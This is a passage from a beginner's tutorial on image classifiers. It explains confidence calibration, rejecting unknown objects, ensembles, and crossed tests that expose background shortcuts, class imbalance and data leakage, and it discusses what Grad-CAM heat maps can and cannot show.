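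Roschewitz and colleagues added unrelated close-ups of textures to the set used for the correction. About one texture for every ten ordinary images was enough to improve calibration on changed images in all eight tasks, although it often made the percentages less accurate on familiar ones. A beginner can more simply fit the temperature on photos from a place not in the training set, and keep another new place for the final test. One such place can't represent every room, but the model will at least probably make some mistakes there.

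### Declining to answer

If a wrong answer would have serious consequences, the user can ignore any answer below a chosen confidence. In the three-bin example, accepting only answers above 95% leaves 60 photos, of which 54 are right. Accuracy rises from 81% to 90%, but 40 photos go unanswered, including 27 that the model had classified correctly. Whether this is worthwhile depends on whether a person can check those 40.

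A threshold is much less effective against unknown objects. Hein and colleagues set one that accepted 95% of the familiar test images, then counted how many unknown pictures also passed:

| Pictures shown to the CIFAR-10 network | Passed, ordinary training | Passed, also trained on noise |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 78.3% | 14.6% |
| CIFAR-100 objects | 71.5% | 72.0% |
| Classrooms | 66.7% | 68.0% |
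| Random noise | 81.8% | 0.0% |

These networks were trained from scratch, and a modern backbone may separate unknown objects better. With two classes, temperature scaling can't help a threshold reject unknown objects, because it changes the percentages but not how the photos rank. A suitably adjusted threshold accepts exactly the same photos as before.

For the last column, Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training set and trained the network to give every class the same percentage on them. It learned to do this perfectly for noise and fairly well for house numbers, but not at all for classrooms or for objects more like the ones it was trained to recognize. A "none of these" class is likely to have the same weakness.

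A beginner makes such a class by photographing things that are not a mug, a spoon or a key. Children seem to find the idea natural. In a later study described in the thesis *Exploring Machine Teaching with Children*, they expected to fix errors in their imagined applications by adding more data or anticipating negative examples. But the model learns this class like any other, from what its photos have in common. If they all show the bare table, the model may learn that any object on the table means "not none", and still call a shoe a mug. The photos should include many different objects in the same places as the mug, especially ones easily confused with the taught classes, such as bowls and pens, although they can't cover every possible object.

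*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a specially designed extra class to the network and proves that the original classes can then no longer reach arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data. Far enough from that data, a ReLU network assigns the input to the extra class. This change to the network prevents the problem described by Hein's theorem. The extra class may still miss a shoe on the kitchen table, because a backbone may give the shoe features quite similar to those of the mugs.

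### Comparing several models

Another approach is to train several models and see whether they agree. Each one fits the training photos, but they can give different answers for unfamiliar pictures because the training photos don't determine those answers. If one model gives 99% to "mug" and another gives 99% to "key", their average is close to 50% for each, which shows the disagreement.

In Ovadia's table, averaging ten networks gave the lowest error in every column, and about five networks provided most of the benefit. Roschewitz and colleagues found that averaging even three helped, and that on changed images, correcting each model's temperature before averaging worked better than correcting it afterward. Adding texture pictures to the correction had helped single models but often made the averaged groups worse.

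The beginner's version is weaker because every model uses the same backbone. Ovadia and colleagues trained each network separately from a random start, so the networks could learn different features. They also tried two methods that varied only the last layer, and on distorted images these did little better than an ordinary network and sometimes worse. *Classifier Ensemble for Efficient Uncertainty Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a more encouraging result with several small classifiers trained on one shared backbone. Combining their answers lowered ECE on CIFAR-100 and on a reduced version of ImageNet. A beginner could do something similar, but lower ECE on those collections doesn't establish that the method works in a new room.

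The models will differ more if they train on different photos. A user who has tested ten places by leaving two out of training at a time already has five such models. If the five disagree on a new photo, that is a good reason to doubt the answer. Agreement is less informative, because if the mug was on the worktop in every session, all five may have learned to recognise the worktop instead of the mug.

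### What the percentage is good for

Confidence is most useful for comparing pictures taken under similar conditions. A user with 500 unsorted photos from the training room will probably find more mistakes by checking the least confident answers first than by checking at random. Confidence is also useful for the kind of test Sandy ran, changing one thing and watching the percentage. If "mug" falls from 98% to 55% when someone slides a sheet of paper under the mug, the table was contributing to the answer.

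The percentage doesn't show why the model chose its answer. The toy bird classifier gave 97% to "landbird" for a waterbird because the land was familiar, and nobody could distinguish that answer from a correct one by the percentage alone. The percentage also doesn't show whether the object belongs to any of the classes, or how much of an unclear photo's score comes from unequal class sizes in training.

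A user who wants to rely on "above 95%" in a new room has to take photos there and count how many of the answers scored above 95% are right.

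## How the faults conceal one another, and an order for checking them

A classifier's accuracy in a new room can show that it fails there, but not why. A background shortcut, unequal class sizes and memorised frames can each make it label a bottle as a mug, and one fault can cancel the effect of another.

A user films a mug on a kitchen table and keeps 360 frames, but keeps only 40 frames of a bottle on a desk. The software randomly assigns 80% of the 400 frames to the training set and 20% to the test set. The test set then has 80 frames, about 72 of the mug and 8 of the bottle, and the model classifies all 80 correctly.

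This score rules out very little. It shows that the model does more than always answer "mug", which would have scored about 90%. But a model that ignores both objects and only distinguishes a kitchen table from a desk would also score 100%. So would a model that matches each test frame to the most similar training frame, because about 96% of the test frames have an immediate neighbour in training. A bias towards the larger class wouldn't show either, because it changes the answer only for doubtful photos, and the test frames look too much like the training frames to be doubtful.

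### Four cells of ten photos

The user can separate these explanations with a *crossed test*, which shows each object in each place. Two objects and two places make four cells. The user takes ten new photos for each cell on another day, alternating between the objects and moving the object and the camera between photos. These invented results show the pattern that each fault would leave:

| What the model does | Mug, kitchen | Mug, desk | Bottle, desk | Bottle, kitchen |
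|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the objects | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Uses only the background | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Favours the larger class when in doubt | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Has memorised its frames | 8 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Uses the background and favours the larger class | 10 | 8 | 8 | 1 |

A model that uses only the background gets the familiar combinations right and the swapped ones wrong. A model biased towards the larger class labels bottles as mugs in both places but still gets the mugs right. A model that has memorised its frames relies on a new photo resembling one of them, so it makes mistakes even on the mug in the kitchen, and a second session would probably produce different mistakes.

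In the last row, 9 of the 13 mistakes fall on the bottle in the kitchen, where the background and the class sizes both favour "mug". When only one of the four cells is bad, the cause is often two faults together. It could also be glare from the kitchen window on the bottle, which the user can check by closing the curtains and repeating the test for that cell.

The test can distinguish the effects of two conditions only if it varies them separately. If a keyboard stood beside the bottle in every training photo, moving the bottle to the kitchen without the keyboard changes both the background and the nearby object. Wang and Lu avoided this problem with UrbanCars, a set of artificial car pictures. They replaced only the background in one set of pairs, removed only a second object pasted beside the car in another, and changed both in a third. The user can do the same by photographing the bottle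 in the kitchen with the keyboard and then without it.

### What ten photos can show

Ten photos give only a rough estimate of a cell's accuracy, and the *Clopper–Pearson interval* shows how rough. Its lower limit is the accuracy at which a model would get the observed score or higher only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the accuracy at which it would get that score or lower only 2.5% of the time. If the model gets all ten photos right, the lower limit L satisfies L¹⁰ = 0.025, so L is 69%.

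| Right out of 10 | 95% interval for the true accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 8 | 44% to 97% |
| 5 | 19% to 81% |
| 0 | 0% to 31% |

Ten right in one cell and none in another is clear evidence of a difference, but ten and seven could be chance. If a model is equally good in both cells and makes three mistakes in 20 photos, all three will be in the same cell about one time in five. The memorising model's scores of 8, 4, 7 and 5 are therefore hard to tell from those of a model that is mediocre everywhere.

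To look for a background shortcut, the user can pool cells and compare the 20 photos of familiar combinations with the 20 of swapped ones. Getting all 20 in a group right raises the lower limit on accuracy to 83%, provided the photos really differ from one another.

### Why a correct repair can look like a failure

Suppose the correct class's lead over the other class is the sum of three contributions. The object contributes 1.5 points. The place adds 2 points if it matches the training photos and subtracts 2 if it conflicts. The class sizes add ln 9, or about 2.2, for a mug and subtract the same for a bottle. The 1.5 and the 2 are assumed values. The classifier is right when the lead is positive.

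| Repair | Mug, kitchen | Mug, desk | Bottle, desk | Bottle, kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 | −2.7 |
| Equal class sizes | 3.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Both objects in both places | 3.7 | 3.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Both repairs | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Before any repair, the model correctly classifies three of the four combinations of object and place. After the user equalises the classes, it gets only two right, because its bias towards "mug" had been offsetting the misleading desk background when the mug was on the desk. If the user instead photographs both objects in both places but leaves the class sizes unequal, the model misclassifies the bottle on the desk. A user who judged either repair by total accuracy would undo it, although the model needs both.

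Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, measured this effect with two shortcuts. They built UrbanCars by pasting a car onto a city or country background, with a second object such as a fire hydrant or a cow beside it. The model had to name the type of car, "urban" (such as a hatchback) or "country" (such as a truck). In training, the background and the second object each matched the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. The researchers then tried several repairs, including one that discards training pictures until every group has the same number. The groups depend on which shortcuts someone has labelled:

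| Shortcuts labelled | Accuracy on the training mix | Change if the background conflicts | Change if the second object conflicts | Change if both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Second object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

With ordinary training, the two shortcuts lowered accuracy by 15.3 and 11.2 points separately but by 69.2 points together. A user who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither was serious, because the model could still get the right answer from the other shortcut. Removing one shortcut made the model fail much more often on pictures where the other pointed to the wrong answer. Removing both worked best for the hardest pictures, but it lowered accuracy on the training mix to 71.1%, probably because making all eight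 groups the same size leaves only about 1% of the training pictures.

Li and colleagues conclude that reducing one shortcut increases reliance on the other. Alavi (2026) offers another explanation for the same pattern in *Peel, Don't Whack*. In a simplified linear model, removing one shortcut leaves the other's weight unchanged, but nothing is left to outweigh it when it is wrong. The mug and bottle sums work in the same way. A larger drop in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the model relies more on the remaining shortcut than it did before.

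Alavi also proves that, in this linear model, removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy on other groups. The UrbanCars results are consistent with this. Subtracting the last column from the accuracy on the training mix gives the model's accuracy on the hardest pictures, which was about 28% with ordinary training and 57%, 31% and 65% after the three repairs. So accuracy in the worst cell of a crossed test is a better guide to whether a repair helped than total accuracy.

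To test the theory on photographs, Alavi added a watermark to the waterbirds task as a second shortcut:

| Shortcut removed | Only the watermark conflicts | Only the background conflicts | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Background | 93.5% | | 93.4% |
| Watermark | | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| Both | | | 98.2% |

Retraining only the last layer of a pretrained network still raised worst-group accuracy to 95.7%, which is encouraging for users whose tools train little more than that layer.

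The same calculation should include class sizes. Alavi first predicted that, with only the background repaired, training could tolerate wrong labels on 10% of the pictures, but accuracy broke down at a lower error rate. The smaller class made up 21% of the pictures, and accounting for this imbalance lowered the prediction to 3%, which matched the results. Alavi discloses extensive use of AI tools, including for drafting the proofs, so an independent check would be valuable.

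A repair doesn't always expose another shortcut. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) tested two repair methods on face photos with several misleading attributes, and both raised worst-group accuracy for every attribute. Li and colleagues' evidence from ordinary photographs is also weaker than their evidence from UrbanCars. Many of ImageNet's training photos of cartons have a watermark across the middle, and adding a watermark to test photos raised a model's accuracy on cartons by 30 percentage points. In a model trained to rely less on texture, the gain was 36 points. But ImageNet has only 50 validation photos per class, so the six-point difference comes from three photos.

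A test that only counts wrong answers can also miss shortcuts when a classifier uses several. Alavi planted eight clues in pictures of cats and dogs. Changing one clue rarely changed the answer, because the other seven still supported it, and a test that counted changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs. A test that measured changes in the scores found all eight. In a crossed test, the user should therefore also record the classifier's confidence. If it labels all ten mugs on the desk correctly but at 70% confidence instead of 99%, the background probably still matters.

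### Repairs that create or hide another fault

Suppose the user puts nine copies of each of the 40 bottle frames into the collection, then splits it at random. Almost every bottle frame in the test set will have a copy in the training set, because the chance that its other eight copies all landed in the test set is about 1 in 390,000. The test set will appear to contain about 72 bottles, and the model will get nearly all of them right. This high score hides the model's weakness on bottles, which the copies were meant to fix.

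*Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (2020) examined this mistake in research on predicting premature birth, where researchers often generate artificial examples of the rarer outcome. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a survey of a popular method for generating them, reports that more than 20 such studies had near-perfect scores that collapsed once the data were split before generating examples. The survey also examined 71 papers on the method. In 34, the researchers state that they generated examples only from training data, and in 36 they don't specify. These studies used tables of measurements, but copied photos leak in the same way.

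Augmenting before the split also puts versions of the same photo in both the training and test sets. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) compares earlier studies of retinal photos. One study turned 5,318 photos into 21,272 before splitting them and reported 96.1% accuracy, while another split its 1,841 photos first and reported 86.1%. The studies used different photos, so we can't attribute the whole gap to leakage. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) adds that a model may learn quirks of the altered copies, which can't be detected if the test set also contains altered copies.

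Balancing the classes leaves the groups within them unequal. The waterbirds training set has 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds, so balancing the classes by weight would count each waterbird about 3.3 times. The 56 waterbirds on land would then count as about 185 pictures and the 1,057 on water as about 3,497, still 19 to 1. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) notes that balancing classes is still surprisingly good at raising worst-group accuracy, and it doesn't require group labels. One reason may be that unequal class sizes are themselves a shortcut. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that the larger number of landbirds acted as one in this dataset. But weights can't help a group with no photos. If the user counts each bottle frame nine times, the bottles count as 360 frames, all of them on the desk.

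Collecting more photos can also leave a fault in place. If the user films 320 more frames of the bottle on a balcony, both classes have 360 frames, so they are balanced. But only one object appears in each of the three places, so the classifier can still predict the label from the background.

A few conflict images may not be enough either, because the model can memorise them, as the bird classifier probably did with the 56 waterbirds on land. If the user adds a short burst of photos of the bottle in the kitchen, a random split puts near-copies of the memorised photos in the test set. The model classifies these correctly, so the shortcut appears to be gone.

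### What heat maps add

Grad-CAM, the method that Ho-Lam and Nguyen used on leaf photos, can suggest shortcuts that the user hasn't thought of. The last layers of a network such as MobileNet describe a photo on a coarse grid, typically 7 by 7 squares, with many features in each square. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for the chosen class would rise if each feature rose, and averages this over the grid to get a weight for the feature. The heat in a square is then

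heat = the larger of 0 and (weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …)

The software enlarges the grid and lays it over the photo as a heat map. If the maps for the mug are mostly hot on the kitchen table, the user has good reason to test whether the classifier relies on the table. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) found that summaries of many maps can also reveal shortcuts that barely affect accuracy.

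The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) tests Grad-CAM on a model trained to associate a white square in the corner with cars. The hottest point was on the square in every photo that had one, and it was still in that corner in 92% of the photos that didn't. The textbook treats this as a strength of Grad-CAM, since it reveals the shortcut even when the square is absent. But a user who saw only photos without the square would see heat on an empty corner and have nothing in the photos to explain it.

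A heat map concentrated on the object is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the background. Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization*, trained models on pet photos in which the background revealed the species, and also trained them to produce maps concentrated on the animal. In one of these models, about 62% of the heat fell on the animal. Yet swapping the background changed roughly three quarters of the answers, and with only the animal visible, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is an extreme case, because ordinary training doesn't shape the maps in this way. But information about the background can spread through a network's layers into the squares that cover the animal, and this could also happen in an ordinary model.

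Heat maps are also poor at revealing reliance on blur or lighting, which affect large parts of a picture. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested several kinds of explanation, including four heat-map methods but not Grad-CAM. The heat maps could confirm reliance on a visible tag that the researchers already suspected, but they were unreliable for a blurred background. They also highlighted the tag in models that didn't use it. In a study with 200 people, those who hadn't been warned about a shortcut did not reliably reject the faulty models with any of the methods tested.

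The user should therefore test whether the classifier relies on a hot region. *Explaining Basketball Shot Classifications with Grad-CAM* (2026) does this with video clips by blurring a region that the maps often highlighted and measuring the change in accuracy. With a mug, the user can cover the suspect area with paper or move the mug elsewhere.

### An order for the checks

The cheapest checks come first, along with those that the later ones depend on.

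1. *Count the sessions for each class.* A grid of objects against places takes a few minutes and needs no training. In the mug and bottle case, it shows one session per class and two empty cells, which is enough to make the 100% score meaningless.
2. *Split by session.* If the test contains near-copies, every figure calculated from it will be too high. With only one session per class, this user can't make such a split and has to take new photos before going further.
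3. *Read the confusion matrix.* It shows which classes the model confuses, and in which direction. With six objects and five places, a full crossed test would have 30 cells, so the user can start with the two objects that the model confuses most.
4. *Run the crossed test.* The matrix shows bottles labelled as mugs, but not whether the kitchen or the class sizes caused the mistake.
5. *Collect the missing combinations.* The user photographs every object in every place, over several sessions, and then equalises the class sizes. Doing both before judging the result avoids rejecting a repair that has merely exposed another fault.
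6. *Retest on photos that played no part in the repair.* The 40 crossed photos showed the user what to fix, and they may now be in the training set, so the final test needs a new session.

Suppose the user takes 40 new photos of each object in each place, spread over four sessions, and trains on these 160 instead of the old frames. On a later day, a new crossed test gives 10, 9, 9 and 8 right out of ten. That is 36 out of 40, or 90%, with an interval from 76% to 97%. The true accuracy in the weakest cell, at 8 out of 10, could still be as low as 44%, so the user should take another 20 or 30 photos for that cell before relying on the classifier there. All these photos come from the kitchen and the desk, so if the user also wants to use the classifier in the hallway, they have to test it there too.
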